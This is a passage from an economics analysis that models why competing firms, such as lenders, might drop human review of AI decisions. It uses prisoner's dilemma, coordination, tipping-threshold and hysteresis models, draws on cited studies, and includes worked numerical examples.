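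*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

Firms divide total sales equally. Each chooses the share *αᵢ* of its tasks to automate and pays an integration cost of *kαᵢ*²/2 per task, which grows faster as the firm reaches tasks that are harder to hand over. Its profit per task is

*πᵢ* = *π*₀ + *sαᵢ* − *kαᵢ*²/2 − (*ℓ*/*N*)(*αᵢ* + Σ*αⱼ*),

where *π*₀ is profit if nobody automates and Σ*αⱼ* is the sum of rivals' shares. Automating slightly more adds *s* and costs *ℓ*/*N* + *kαᵢ*. These are equal at the firm's best rate,

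*αᵢ* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If all firms agreed on one rate *a*, each would bear *ℓ*/*N* for every one of the *N* firms, or *ℓ* in all. Profit per task would then change by (*s* − *ℓ*)*a* − *ka*²/2, which is highest at

*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

When both rates lie between zero and one, firms acting separately automate too much by *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. The excess grows with the number of firms because each firm then bears a smaller share of the harm it causes.

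Higher automation rates at rival firms reduce a firm's profit but do not change its own best rate. In Cooper and John's notation, *V*₂ is negative and *V*₁₂ is zero, so there is an externality without strategic complementarity, and the reaction slope is zero.

Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of what they lose. With *w* = 1, this gives *s* = 0.7 and *ℓ* = 0.35. If *k* = 1 and there are many firms, each automates 70% of its tasks, twice the joint optimum of 35%. If every firm automated 35%, each firm's profit would be higher than without automation by about 6% of its original wage bill. At 70%, profit is the same as without automation, and workers have lost income.

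With seven firms, each automates 65%. The table shows how one firm's profit differs from its profit if nobody automates, as a percentage of its original wage bill:

| The firm's rate | Rivals automate nothing | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | +16.6 | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| 65% | +21.1 | +10.6 | +1.6 |
| *Gain from the higher rate* | *+4.5* | *+4.5* | *+4.5* |

Rivals' automation can take away most of the firm's profit from automating, but the firm always earns 4.5 more by choosing 65% over 35%. If all six rivals kept a promise to stop at 35%, the firm would earn more but would still choose 65%.

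The result holds under several changes to the model, including some that give firms a reason to automate less when their rivals automate more. If widespread automation lowers wages, replacing a worker saves less, so each firm gains less from automating as others automate. AI may also produce more per task than a person, which lets a firm take market share by automating. These gains cancel out when every firm pursues them, but competing for market share pushes automation further above the joint optimum. With more than two firms, this competition also makes their automation rates strategic substitutes near the equilibrium, because when rivals have expanded, extra output wins less market share and the market itself is smaller. The model measures profits and wages in money, so it leaves out what buyers gain if better AI lowers prices.

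An industry can also change suddenly in this model. Suppose there are no integration costs, and automating a task saves a firm 12 but costs the industry 50 in sales. With four firms, each bears 12.5 of the loss it causes, so none automates. If a fifth firm enters, each bears only 10, and all five automate everything. Each firm is responding to the number of competitors and would automate even if the others kept their workers, so this is not tipping. If the fifth firm left, automation would stop paying again.

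The same algebra could describe the removal of human oversight. Suppose unreviewed decisions lead to scandals that drive customers away from the whole industry. A lender that dismisses its reviewers saves their wages, while the loss of business is spread across all lenders. Automating is dominant in the same way only if a scandal costs lenders the same amount whether or not they have reviewers. If customers moved to lenders that still had reviewers, automation would become less attractive as it spread.

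### Why a similar demand link can produce two equilibria

In the layoff-trap model, a firm that loses 100 in sales loses 100 in profit whether people or AI do its work, so rivals' layoffs lower its profit equally either way. In Banerjee and Wang's worked example, losing 100 in sales lowers profit by 80 at a firm with a team but by only 50 at an automated firm, because more of the automated firm's costs are AI fees, which fall with sales, and fewer are fixed salaries.

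If AI fees took the same share of revenue with or without a team, a firm's gain from automating would be the payroll it saved, and automating would be its dominant strategy, whatever rivals did. Banerjee and Wang place the layoff trap result in the range where their own model has only the automated equilibrium.

Human review could instead be the variable cost and AI the fixed one. A lender whose officers spend twelve minutes on each file can employ fewer of them when applications fall, but the annual licence for an AI system may cost the same as before. Losing a customer then hurts an automated lender more, because a lender with officers saves the cost of reviewing the file. In that case, a shrinking market would make automation less attractive. Which model fits an industry therefore depends partly on its contracts with staff and AI suppliers.

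### People who delegate without checking

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies the prisoner's dilemma to individuals. Each person either checks AI output when the stakes require it or accepts whatever looks good enough. Let *T* be the payoff from delegating while the other person checks, *R* the payoff when both check, *P* when both delegate, and *S* from checking alone. Hila assumes that

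*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*,

which makes delegation dominant. This ordering is a premise of the argument, and Hila does not derive it from the costs and benefits of checking.

Hila supports this claim with the economist Mancur Olson's account of free riding. One person's checking adds very little to the reliability of what a whole society knows, so the public benefit gives that person little reason to check. But people also check to catch mistakes that would hurt them personally. Delegation is dominant only if the effort of checking outweighs this private benefit as well. That is plausible for someone sending a routine email, but much less so for a credit officer who will have to answer for a bad loan.

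Hila also expects that a lasting minority who check could keep delegation from becoming universal. Such a minority cannot exist in equilibrium if delegation is dominant for everyone, so at least some people must have different payoffs from those in the table.

Other parts of the argument point to strategic complements. People who would rather check their work are drawn into delegating, in Hila's account of "delegation lock-in", because refusing puts them at a disadvantage once most others delegate. The formula for the payoff from delegating has the same feature:

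*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P*(*n*) is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort involved, and *r* measures the benefit of working the way others do. Quality eventually falls as errors spread, while the last term keeps rising.

The formula gives no payoff for checking, so it cannot show that delegation is dominant. Suppose *n* is a share and delegating is worth 6 − 2*n* + 5*n*. If checking is always worth 5, the gain from delegating is 1 + 3*n*, so everyone delegates whatever the others do. If checking is always worth 7, the gain is −1 + 3*n*, and there are two stable equilibria, separated by a tipping threshold at *n* = 1/3.

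Pay and targets can make the same difference inside a firm. If credit officers earn a bonus for each file, each gains by skimming files whatever colleagues do. But if a manager dismisses anyone who falls well below the average number of files, each officer's best choice depends on the others. An officer who reads carefully and finishes 40 files a day keeps the job if the others do the same, but loses it if they skim 120. This rule puts the officers in a coordination game, and the manager could restore careful reading by lowering the target for all of them at once.

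Hila also describes a coordination game, but the choice there is whether members of a small group disclose their use of AI and record their sources. Each member does best by matching the others.

### Competition over output and the race to develop AI

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, asks why higher productivity has not led to much shorter working hours, and argues that the race to develop advanced AI has a similar structure. Like Cooper and John, Dasdan distinguishes externalities from strategic complementarity. The core theorem covers games in which each player either restrains itself or seeks an advantage. If seeking an advantage is every player's dominant strategy, the only equilibrium is for all of them to seek one, even if they would all prefer universal restraint.

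The reverse does not always hold. Earlier versions of the paper treated a single bad equilibrium as proof of dominance, and the revision of November 2026 limits that claim to identical players. One of Dasdan's examples shows why. Two firms become twice as productive. Each can halve its hours and keep its output, or keep its hours and double its output. They divide a fixed revenue of 100 in proportion to output, and the large firm starts with three quarters of the market. After operating costs, the figures imply these profits, with the large firm's first:

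| | Small firm restrains | Small firm expands |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm restrains | 62.5 and 18.8 | 47.5 and 27.5 |
| Large firm expands | 60.7 and 8.0 | 50 and 12.5 |

The small firm expands whatever the large one does. The large firm would hold back if the small firm did, but it knows the small firm will not, so both expand, even though both would earn more if both held back.

This model gives little support to the idea that competition for market share makes firms copy one another. The small firm gains about 8.8 by expanding if the large firm restrains itself, but only about 4.5 if the large firm expands. Dasdan's formulas imply that every firm with less than half the market likewise gains less from expanding when all its rivals expand than when none does.

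Dasdan argues that accelerating is the dominant strategy for AI developers by considering two cases. If other developers slow down, a developer that accelerates gains a decisive lead. If they accelerate, a developer that slows down becomes obsolete. The second case could also occur in a coordination game, so the argument for dominance depends on the first. In that case, the developer must weigh its lead against the added risk of an accident that would harm it too. Dasdan acknowledges that this comparison is informal and that the race may be an assurance problem, in which each developer would hold back if confident that the others would. In one formal model that Dasdan cites, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for some parameter values.

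These developers are deciding how fast to build AI, which differs from a bank's decision about human review. Dasdan suggests that firms making ordinary adoption decisions may be unable to give up even small efficiencies when competitors adopt AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about firms that keep strict oversight, this applies only once rivals have automated.

### Promises, partial agreements and temporary pushes

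Suppose four of the seven firms in the layoff-trap example agree to maximise their joint profit. They cut automation from 65% to 50%, while the three firms outside the agreement stay at 65%. Compared with no automation anywhere, each member's gain rises from 1.6% to about 2.8% of its original wage bill. Each outsider gains more, at 4.6%. A member that left while the remaining three members continued the agreement would gain 3.1%, so each member has a reason to leave.

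In the nine-firm coordination game, a large enough group of firms can change what the others prefer by switching together. If all nine have automated and six bring back their reviewers together, the other three each have only two automated rivals and prefer to bring theirs back too. The six need to trust one another while they switch, but no enforcement is needed afterwards because no firm wants to automate again.

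Repeated contact can make promises credible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan examines an arrangement in which all players keep their promise until they detect a breach, and then abandon it for good. Let *G* be what a player gains in one period by breaking the promise and *v* the amount it loses in each later period if cooperation ends. With a probability *ψ* of detection and no false alarms, the promise holds if

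*δ* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *ψv*),

where *δ* is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period.

For the two lenders in the example of harm without strategic complements, *G* is 3 and *v* is 2. If each always notices when the other drops its reviewers, *δ* must be at least 0.6. If the chance of noticing is 20% in each period, *δ* must be at least 0.88, and if it is 5%, about 0.97. A lender that discounts next year's profits by 10% would therefore keep its promise if it faced a 20% chance of detection each year, but not a 5% chance. Broken promises are hard to detect because a lender can keep its officers on the payroll while giving them too little time to question anything.

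Even with such a promise, automation by both lenders is also still an equilibrium, because each will automate if it expects the other to do so regardless. Repetition therefore makes the dilemma resemble a coordination game, in which trust matters, but the lenders must keep monitoring each other.

A temporary penalty can be enough in a coordination game, but in a one-shot dilemma it has to stay in place. In the layoff trap, a charge of *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) per automated task corrects the excess automation, which is 30% of the wage in the seven-firm example. The charge must continue as long as displaced workers earn less than before, and it falls to zero if they recover all their income.

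### Observations that would tell the two apart

The most direct way to tell a dilemma from a coordination game is to find out whether a firm would keep human oversight if it were sure that all its rivals would. It would still automate in a dilemma, but not in a coordination game. A manager who says "we would keep our reviewers if everyone did" may only mean that this would be a better world. It is clearer to ask how much the firm would earn by automating while every rival kept its reviewers.

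Researchers also need answers from more than one firm. In Dasdan's example, the large firm would truthfully say that it would restrain itself if its rival did, but restraint by both firms is not an equilibrium because the small firm would automate even if the large firm held back.

Behaviour can provide further evidence:

| Observation | One-shot dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| An outside event makes some rivals restore oversight | Other firms keep automating | Other firms automate less, or switch back if enough rivals do |
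| A temporary penalty for automating ends after all firms have restored oversight | Firms automate again | Firms keep oversight |
| Two markets have the same costs, technology and rules but different histories | Both end up automated | One may be automated and the other not |
| Outside customers spend less, in industries linked by shared demand | No change in the layoff trap | More automation in Banerjee and Wang's model |

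Firms might keep reviewers after a penalty ends because they have already paid to recruit and train them, even if rivals' choices do not affect that decision. A response to lower spending would show that market size affects the gain from automating, but not that the effect is strong enough to produce two equilibria.

Several of the more obvious signs would not distinguish a coordination game from a dilemma. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would fit both the layoff trap and Banerjee and Wang's automated equilibrium. Dasdan says that evidence of a firm earning more by restraining itself while its rivals expand would count against the dilemma, but it would count equally against a coordination game, since a firm that holds out alone loses in both. Dasdan also lists a year-long voluntary pause by the main AI developers, which would be more informative, although it could reflect either a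 coordination game or a dilemma in which developers watch one another closely.

British financial firms report restraint in their use of AI agents, but this does not settle the question either. They may be in an oversight equilibrium, where each firm holds back because the others do. They may also hold back because their regulators expect it, or because the technology is still too unreliable to pay for itself, whatever rivals do. If reliability is the reason, better AI could take the industry directly from oversight being the dominant strategy to automation being dominant, without firms' expectations about one another ever mattering.

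## Tipping thresholds and how small shocks spread

If banks keep human reviewers mainly because their rivals do, a few banks that drop review can lead the rest to drop it too. The number needed depends on the banks' tipping thresholds. In the 1970s, social scientists worked out how such thresholds work while studying neighbourhoods and riots.

### Critical mass

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled how a neighbourhood can change from almost entirely white to almost entirely non-white. Each white household that leaves gives the others a stronger reason to leave, so departures can continue long after whatever started them.

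Heal and Kunreuther (2010) reduce this to a simple game. Each household in a group stays or moves, and values each option by the number of other households in the group that choose it. If all households in a group of eleven stay, staying is worth 10 to each and moving is worth nothing. The critical mass is six households. Once six have moved, staying is worth 4 to each of the remaining five and moving is worth 6, so they move too.

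According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling applied the idea of critical mass to seminars, volleyball games, jaywalking, applause and bank runs, and his main finding was that such situations can have several equilibria.

Evidence on neighbourhood tipping is mixed. Heal and Kunreuther cite a 2008 study by David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein, who found strong signs of tipping in American cities between 1970 and 2000, at fairly low minority shares. NYU DRI's *The Tipping Point* (2009) is by a researcher who had also tested whether mixed neighbourhoods are unstable, and who asked in the post's title whether the tipping point was "mythological". The prediction of instability is the same for a half-automated industry of identical firms, and in both cases it can fail if thresholds differ enough.

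### One threshold in a hundred

The sociologist Granovetter studied those differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. In his example, 100 people stand in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

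If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Similarly, if one country's banks automated and another's did not, observers might credit national culture or better regulators, even though the two sets of banks were almost the same.

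Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*r*) the share whose threshold is *r* or less. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*, which is where the response curve meets the 45-degree line. In the first crowd, the curve lies just one person above the line all the way up, so one missing threshold is enough to make them meet. A crowd with many people at each low threshold would not be so sensitive.

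### Tipping sets

A tipping set is a group of firms whose switch to a new action makes switching the best response for all the others. Heal and Kunreuther test whether a group qualifies by holding its members at the new action and checking whether the only remaining equilibrium is for all the others to switch too. If everyone switching and no one switching are both equilibria, any group of all the firms but one is a tipping set, so the useful question is how small a tipping set can be.

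In the game with nine identical firms, each firm's gain from automating is the number of its automated rivals minus three. The smallest tipping sets are four firms in one direction and six in the other:

| Starting point | Firms that switch | Automated rivals of each other firm | Its gain from automating | What the others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep oversight | 3 automate | 3 | 0 | Nothing, as they are indifferent |
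| All keep oversight | 4 automate | 4 | +1 | The other five automate |
| All have automated | 5 restore oversight | 3 | 0 | Nothing, as they are indifferent |
| All have automated | 6 restore oversight | 2 | −1 | The other three restore oversight |

A firm loses 3 by automating alone, and each automated rival adds 1 to its gain, so more than three rivals must automate before it gains by following. Once every firm has automated, a firm loses 5 by restoring oversight alone, so more than five rivals must restore oversight before it gains by doing the same. If each rival's choice had twice the effect, two firms would be enough to tip the industry into automation, but seven would be needed to tip it back.

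Firms also have a reason to organise only one of these two moves. The four firms that automate see their profits fall from 10 to 5.5, and then to 3 when the others follow, so they would do this only by mistake or because something outside the game pushed them. The six that restore oversight see their profits rise immediately from 3 to 5.5, and then to 10 when the others follow, so they have a good reason to act if they can agree to move together.

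### A cascade that one lender can start

When firms differ, they may switch one after another. Heal and Kunreuther give an abstract example with ten players, which could describe ten lenders that share the cost of review software. A lender that keeps its reviewers earns one unit for every other lender that does the same. Lender number *i* earns 0.91*i* units if it automates, which ranges from 0.91 for lender 1 to 9.1 for lender 10.

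Suppose all ten have reviewers, and each therefore earns 9. Lender 10 then automates:

| Next lender to decide | Earns with reviewers | Earns if automated |
|---|---|---|
| Lender 9 | 8 | 8.19 |
| Lender 8 | 7 | 7.28 |
| Lender 7 | 6 | 6.37 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Lender 1 | 0 | 0.91 |

Each lender that drops review makes it slightly less valuable, just enough for the next lender to drop it too. The cascade also runs in reverse. If all ten have automated and lender 10 brings back its reviewers, lender 1 earns 1 with reviewers and 0.91 without them, so it follows. Lender 2 then follows because 2 exceeds 1.82, and so on up to lender 9. No other lender could trigger a full return on its own. If lender 5 brought back its reviewers, lenders 1 to 4 would follow, but lender 6 would not, because it would earn 5 with reviewers and 5.46 without them.

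Universal oversight is not an equilibrium in this example, although Heal and Kunreuther treat it as one. Lender 10 earns 9.1 by automating and at most 9 with reviewers, so it would automate even if every other lender kept oversight. Replacing 0.91 with 0.895 fixes this, because lender 10 then earns 8.95 by automating and prefers to keep its reviewers, but the others would still follow if it automated. The original figures still show that one lender with a dominant strategy to automate can be enough to end oversight at all ten.

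Lender 1's earnings fall from 9 to 0.91 in this cascade, and the ten lenders' total earnings fall from 90 to about 50. Only lender 10 gains, by 0.1. Each of the other nine is still right to follow, because holding out would earn it even less. In a 2003 study of clubs that people join even though they would be better off if the club did not exist, the economist Avinash Dixit called this entrapment. Among the nine identical firms, entrapment can hurt everyone, cutting each firm's profit from 10 to 3. Granovetter gives an example from research on delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to steal cars but could not refuse without losing status. Managers who automate for fear of standing out are in a similar position.

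### Shocks to the firms and shocks to their payoffs

A shock can change what some firms do without changing anyone's payoffs. For example, a cyberattack might force three lenders to suspend manual review for a month. If three firms are too few to form a tipping set, they return to manual review when the month is over. A shock can also change the payoffs, as when AI becomes cheaper or more accurate. The oversight equilibrium can then disappear without any firm making a mistake or suffering an accident.

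The smooth model, in which each firm chooses what share of its decisions to automate, shows how. Set its cost parameter at 1, and let *t* be an extra profit per unit of automation, which grows as AI gets cheaper. If rivals automate an average share *a*, a firm's best response is

3*a*² − 2*a*³ + *t*,

or the nearest possible share if this is below 0% or above 100%. The equilibria are then:

| Extra profit *t* | Stable equilibrium with most oversight | Tipping threshold | Stable equilibrium with most automation |
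|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 15% | 27% | 100% |
| 0.10 | None | None | 100% |

As AI gets cheaper, the level of automation rises slightly and the tipping threshold falls towards it. At *t* = 0, tipping the industry would take a jump of 50 percentage points, but at *t* = 0.09 a jump of 12 points is enough. A series of price cuts can therefore change an industry very little while allowing smaller shocks to tip it. At about *t* = 0.096, the equilibrium and the threshold meet at 21% and both disappear.

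On a graph with *t* on the horizontal axis and the share of automated decisions on the vertical axis, the equilibria form a curve shaped like a stretched S. The lower part, which contains the equilibria with the most oversight, starts at the left and rises to 21% at *t* = 0.096. The curve then turns back and climbs to the left through the unstable equilibria, which are the tipping thresholds. At *t* = −0.096 and a share of 79%, it turns right again and continues along the top through the equilibria with the most automation. Each turning point is a fold. If *t* rises past 0.096, an industry on the lower part has no nearby equilibrium left, so it must move all the way to the top part.

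The change can look slow at first. Suppose *t* rises from 0.09 to 0.10, just past the fold, and firms keep adjusting to one another's latest choices. They take about 20 rounds to go from 15% to 25%, ten more to reach 45%, and five more to reach 100%.

A fold can occur even if the average firm stays the same. Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds are close together, a few people riot and the rest watch. As the thresholds spread out, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to almost 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. A wider spread adds people with very low thresholds, who eventually start a cascade that reaches nearly everyone else. Differences among firms can thus remove one of two equilibria, in this case the one with less participation.

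### Why the old conditions do not bring back the old state

Suppose *t* rises to 0.10, the industry automates completely, and *t* then returns to zero. Complete automation is still stable at *t* = 0, so no firm returns to human review. Firms return only when *t* falls below −0.096, the other fold. This persistence of a new state after its cause has gone is called hysteresis. Among the nine identical firms, a subsidy of more than 3 leads all of them to automate, but reversing the change takes a penalty of more than 5.

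Hysteresis can also occur without complementarity, because a lender that has dismissed its credit officers would have to pay to hire and train new ones. A lasting change after a brief shock therefore does not prove that there are two equilibria. Where complementarity and rehiring costs are both present, they reinforce each other, and the longer lenders wait, the harder it is to go back to using credit officers.

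Lost skill is probably the most important of these costs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an AI system erodes the skills needed to oversee it. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines improve, and so are least prepared when a machine fails. People who approve one AI action after another stop reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Newcomers who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill.

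Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread through training. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an AI system did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may teach the system to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. They present this loop only as a possibility, and their paper reviews existing studies without reporting new data. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's long series of actions in real time.

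In the nine-firm game, lost skill raises the gain from automating, because weaker review is worth less. Let *h* be the yearly loss in the value of a firm's review, so that the gain from automating becomes *n* − 3 + *h*, where *n* is the number of automated rivals:

| Loss of value *h* | Firms that must restore oversight to bring back the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 9 |
| 1 | 7 of 9 |
| 2 | 8 of 9 |
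| More than 3 | No number is enough, because automating is a dominant strategy |

If firms could retrain their staff, *h* would fall again, but someone would have to bear the losses in the meantime. Reviewers can also lose skill while still employed, because officers who agree with the AI on almost every file get little practice in finding its mistakes. If this pushes *h* above 3, the oversight equilibrium disappears even though no firm has yet automated and the price of AI has not changed.

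Dismantling review teams has a similar effect. A firm that wants its reviewers back may find that the software and courses it once shared with other lenders are gone, and that nobody remembers why the credit committee set its old limits. The whole industry has lost these, so the first firm to bring reviewers back pays to rebuild what later firms can use.

Automation may also hide the evidence that would justify a return to human decision-making. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models firms that each let an AI system choose their business model from a large catalogue. Each system learns only from the results of its own choices. The market settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each system predicts those results almost perfectly but may be wrong about options it never tries. For example, a lender's AI could underrate human review indefinitely because it sees no recent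 loans that a person has reviewed. Managers can disturb this equilibrium by adding a new business model to the catalogue, but the paper finds that they rationally decline to do so if profits are high enough. This result is theoretical, and organisations run entirely by people can fall into the same trap, according to the paper's introduction.

### A temporary cash shortage in India

The best measurement of a short shock with lasting effects comes from a technology other than AI. On 8 November 2016 the Indian government cancelled the two highest-value banknotes, which made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation. People could deposit old notes, but banks did not have enough new ones to replace them. Cash was scarce until January and back to normal in February.

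Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, studied how a cash shortage affected the use of a mobile-phone wallet that let shops take payments from customers' bank accounts. Joining cost a small shop almost nothing. The number of transactions rose by more than 150% in the first week, and use did not fall back when cash returned.

The researchers compared districts to separate the effect of the cash shortage from that of other national events. New notes reached the public through certain bank branches, and districts where those banks had a small share of deposits ran shorter of cash. A district one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage had a 55% larger increase in the value of wallet payments and a 20% larger increase in the number of shops using the wallet. New shops also kept joining faster in the more exposed districts for months after the shortage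 ended. The researchers stress this because one-off joining costs could explain why existing users stayed, but generally not why new ones kept arriving.

Shops near cities where the wallet was already common also had more customers who used it. The increase in payments was 19% smaller for every 50 kilometres between a district and the nearest such city. Crouzet and colleagues take this as evidence that the same shock has more lasting effects where adoption is already high, though they cannot entirely rule out other explanations.

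They also fitted a model in which a shop's gain from using the wallet instead of cash is

*Mᵉ* + *CX* − *M*,

where *Mᵉ* is the basic profit from the wallet, *X* the share of other shops that use it, *C* the strength of the complementarity, and *M* the profit from cash. They estimate that adoption would have been 45% lower without the complementarity. A cash shortage half as severe at the start but lasting twice as long would have raised long-run adoption by about another 20%, and spread it more evenly across the country.

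This is strong evidence that complementarity can make the effects of a temporary shock last, but not that an industry has two equilibria. The model has only one equilibrium, partly because shops take time to switch and the supply of cash keeps changing at random. With enough complementarity, adoption is still near zero or near 100% most of the time, so the practical difference may be small. The comparison with lenders is also weaker because a wallet is useless to a shop whose customers don't have it, whereas a lender can automate profitably even if no other lender does. On the other hand, a shop can go back to cash the next day, while a lender that has dismissed its credit officers would need longer to replace them.

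### Who can tip an industry

Heal and Kunreuther prove that the smallest tipping set consists of the players whose choices matter most to others, provided that each player's choice affects all the others equally and the effects add up. In most industries these are likely to be the large firms. Suppose that one of the nine lenders is a big bank whose automation adds 3.5 to every other lender's gain, while each small lender still adds 1. If the big bank automates, each of the other eight gains 0.5 by following, so the bank can tip the industry alone. But it can't reverse the change by bringing back its reviewers, because each small lender would still have seven automated rivals and a gain of 4 from staying automated. Five small lenders would also have to bring back their reviewers before the rest would follow.

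A large player can also tip others by paying costs that the others then avoid. In an earlier version of their paper, Heal and Kunreuther describe how American companies paid to redesign engines and refineries for unleaded petrol, which made the fuel cheaper for other countries to adopt. Germany switched before Italy, and many Italian areas that depended on German motorists began to sell unleaded petrol before the law required it. A big bank that persuades regulators to accept automated lending, or pays a supplier to develop it, could likewise make automation cheaper for its rivals.

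The supplier of an AI system may have even more influence, although it is not a player in these games. If four of the nine identical lenders use the same system and an update removes the step in which an officer approves each loan, those four automate together, even if they never planned to, and the other five then want to follow. A later update could restore the approval step, but it could not bring back officers who had left. No study has measured how often suppliers' decisions change the amount of human review.

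Tipping sets can be even smaller when each firm competes with only a few close rivals. Suppose the nine lenders form a ring, and each competes only with its two neighbours. As before, a lender automates if more than 37.5% of its rivals have, so one automated neighbour is enough. If a single lender automates and stays automated, both its neighbours follow, then their neighbours, and all nine have automated after four rounds. To reverse this, five lenders must restore oversight, because each of the others will restore it only when both its neighbours have.

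Friendships can help a cascade spread or stop it. Granovetter imagined people who give their friends' behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters among 100 people would normally stay out. If that person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, the rioters count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. But when Granovetter's colleague simulated crowds with thresholds from 0 to 99 and different patterns of friendship, the most common result was a single rioter. In such a crowd, each person needs the one before to join first, so the cascade can stop if the extra weight given to friends keeps one person out.

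### Why warning signs are weak

Firms' thresholds become visible only when firms cross them. In the game with nine identical firms, a growing subsidy has no effect until it passes 3, when all nine automate. A regulator tracking adoption would see no change before then. Surveying managers' average attitude toward automation would not help much either, because crowds with almost the same average threshold for joining a riot can end up with one rioter or 100.

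Even perfect knowledge of a population's thresholds may not be enough to predict what a small group drawn from it will do. Granovetter supposed that a city had equal numbers of people with every threshold from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 formed at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody would have a threshold of zero, so no riot could start. Another 14% would have one such person but nobody to join as the second rioter. Just over half the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, while some of the others would have many. A national banking market with a few large lenders is a much smaller sample than a crowd of 100.

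This sensitivity depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how people behave makes cascades less sensitive to small differences between groups, and so more predictable. For example, if the person with threshold 2 occasionally joins a single rioter, a single gap in the thresholds no longer stops the riot. Among lenders, the same randomness would make it risky to rely on one cautious bank to stop a wave of automation.

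In the smooth model, an industry near a fold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so slow recovery may be a warning sign. Suppose firms briefly automate slightly more than usual and then adjust to one another. At *t* = 0.05, about 34% of the disturbance remains after one round of adjustment. At *t* = 0.09, about 78% remains, and at the fold almost all of it does. To use this sign, a regulator would need frequent, consistent data on how many decisions people still review, and enough small disturbances to compare. Surveys that run every two years and change their questions cannot provide this.

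Staffing data would miss the decline of review skill, because the number of reviewers can stay the same while they catch fewer mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring it more directly by planting known errors in an AI system's output and counting how many the reviewers find. If credit officers who once caught nine planted errors in ten now catch five, their bank has less to lose by automating, even if it has not yet dismissed anyone.

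## How expectations and uncertainty decide which equilibrium is reached

Threshold models assume that each firm responds to what its rivals are doing now. But a lender that dismisses its credit officers has to live with that decision for years, so it must also guess what rivals will do over that time. If these guesses matter enough, an industry could move from oversight to automation because firms came to expect it, with no change in technology, costs or rules.

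### History or expectations

Economists have proposed two factors that determine which equilibrium an economy reaches. One is history, where the starting point determines the outcome. The other is expectations, where people's beliefs about the outcome come true because they act on them. *History versus Expectations* (Krugman, 1991) used a simple trade model with adjustment costs to show that the relative importance of the two depends on the economy's parameters. Kiminori Matsuyama reached similar conclusions the same year with a model in which people can change sector only when a random opportunity arrives.

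Banerjee and Wang apply this idea to their regional model of shared demand, in which each firm chooses between a human team and AI. Each firm can reorganise only at random dates. Suppose these dates come every two and a half years on average (a rate *ρ* of 0.4 a year), firms discount future profits at 10% a year (*r* = 0.1), and switching is free. In the worked example with outside owners, having a team pays if more than 52.4% of firms have one.

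A firm that thinks ahead compares this 52.4% with the average share of teams it expects until its next chance, giving more weight to the near future. If *x* is the share today and every other firm automates when it can, the share falls as *xe*^(−*ρt*), and its weighted average is

*x*(*r* + *ρ*)/(*r* + 2*ρ*) = 0.556*x*.

If all the others rebuild instead, the share of firms without teams shrinks at the same rate, so the average share with teams is 1 − 0.556(1 − *x*).

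| Firms with teams today | Average if others automate | Average if others rebuild | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 50% | Automation |
| 30% | 17% | 61% | Either |
| 60% | 33% | 78% | Either |
| 90% | 50% | 94% | Either |
| 97% | 54% | 98% | Teams |

Any starting share between about 14% and 94% can lead to either outcome. At 60%, a firm that looked only at current profits would keep its team. But a firm that expects the others to automate predicts an average share of 33%, so it automates too, and the forecast comes true.

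If 60% of a region's firms start with teams and firms begin to automate, fewer than 14% have teams after about three and a half years. From then on, the teams will not return even if firms generally expect a recovery. Pessimism alone cannot make a region automate when every firm has a team, because something else would first have to remove about 6% of the teams. This protection would disappear if AI could replace 70.5% of a team instead of 70%. The range's upper limit would then pass 100%, and a fully staffed region could automate simply because its firms expected it to.

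History matters more when firms can reorganise less often. If they got a chance only once in ten years on average, the range of starting shares that support both paths would shrink to between 29% and 79%, because rivals' changes would come later and firms would discount their effect on the market more heavily. Switching costs also narrow the range. By Banerjee and Wang's formula, no starting share in this example supports both paths if automating a firm and rebuilding its team together cost more than about 47% of a full team's yearly payroll. Recruiting and training specialists is expensive, so expectations may matter less in lending than the free-switching figures suggest.

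### Private estimates and a single cutoff

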